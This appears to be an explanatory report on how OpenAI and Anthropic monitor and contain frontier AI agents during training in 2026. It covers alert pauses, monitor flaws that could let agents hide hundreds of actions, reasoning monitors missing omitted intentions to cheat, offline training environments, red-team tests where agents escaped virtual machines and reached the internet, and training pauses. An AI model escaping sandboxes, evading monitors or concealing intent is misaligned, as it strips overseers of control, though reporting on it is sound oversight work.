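For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default makes sense for a training run, which can restart later. But an agent may do irreversible damage within those 30 minutes, and OpenAI says it wants shutdown to become automatic for severe cases.

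OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring requires about 20% more computing on top of the work it monitors. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would use about a sixth of a computing cluster (20 parts out of 120), not the fifth that eWeek reports. Monitoring also interrupts work. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary pauses.

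The monitors also have weaknesses. METR and Redwood reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. Reading a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning mentions what the model is about to do. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model is harder to monitor when it leaves out its intention to cheat.

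### Training without the internet

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. It built an "offline world", a large collection of stored web pages that agents can search and browse. The change removes the path that several of these incidents shared. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

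Isolation on this scale takes a lot of work. An OpenAI security engineer wrote anonymously in September that training runs need many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden for a company that did it alone.

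Like any mock service, an offline copy of a website may leave an agent unprepared for live sites, because a stored page can't change in response to the agent's actions. OpenAI says live access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". The remaining evaluations may matter most for deciding whether to promote an agent to the next stage, because they test how it behaves when its actions affect other people.

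OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The agents escaped from virtual machines, reached the live internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be separate. OpenAI repaired the flaws they found. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that these tests had found no route to the internet that was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. That claim does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect.

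### Whether the pauses ended

OpenAI has stopped work several times. In July it paused the use of frontier models on its research clusters for certain runs, including those that could execute code. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The September incident led OpenAI to pause training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October.

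Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious records. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training.

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pauses gave its engineers time to repair the environment, but the September incident came less than a month after the largest run restarted. OpenAI judged when each repair was good enough, and outsiders can check little of that judgment, as METR and Redwood's unverified fixes show. As with Waymo's return to the freeways, the September failure suggests that the evidence for resuming was too weak. However, it was much smaller than July's failure, and OpenAI detected it far sooner.

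### Safety cases before training

Driverless car companies in California must submit a safety case before deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation much earlier, before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate the run, and how they investigate misalignment incidents.

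The proposal takes into account that agents' actions can have real consequences during training. Earlier schemes mostly treated training as preparation and put the gate before release, but the September model reached the internet during training. A safety case for a training run would need arguments that the agents can't reach shared state and that somebody would notice in time if they did.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. This matters under the weakest-link rule because, if nobody can predict what a more capable model will try, the evidence that the sandbox will contain it has to come from tests with less capable ones.

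By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during research, and more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as the model gains access. It was also withholding GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met the company's safety standards. Unlike California's driverless car companies, OpenAI makes these decisions itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review them, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.
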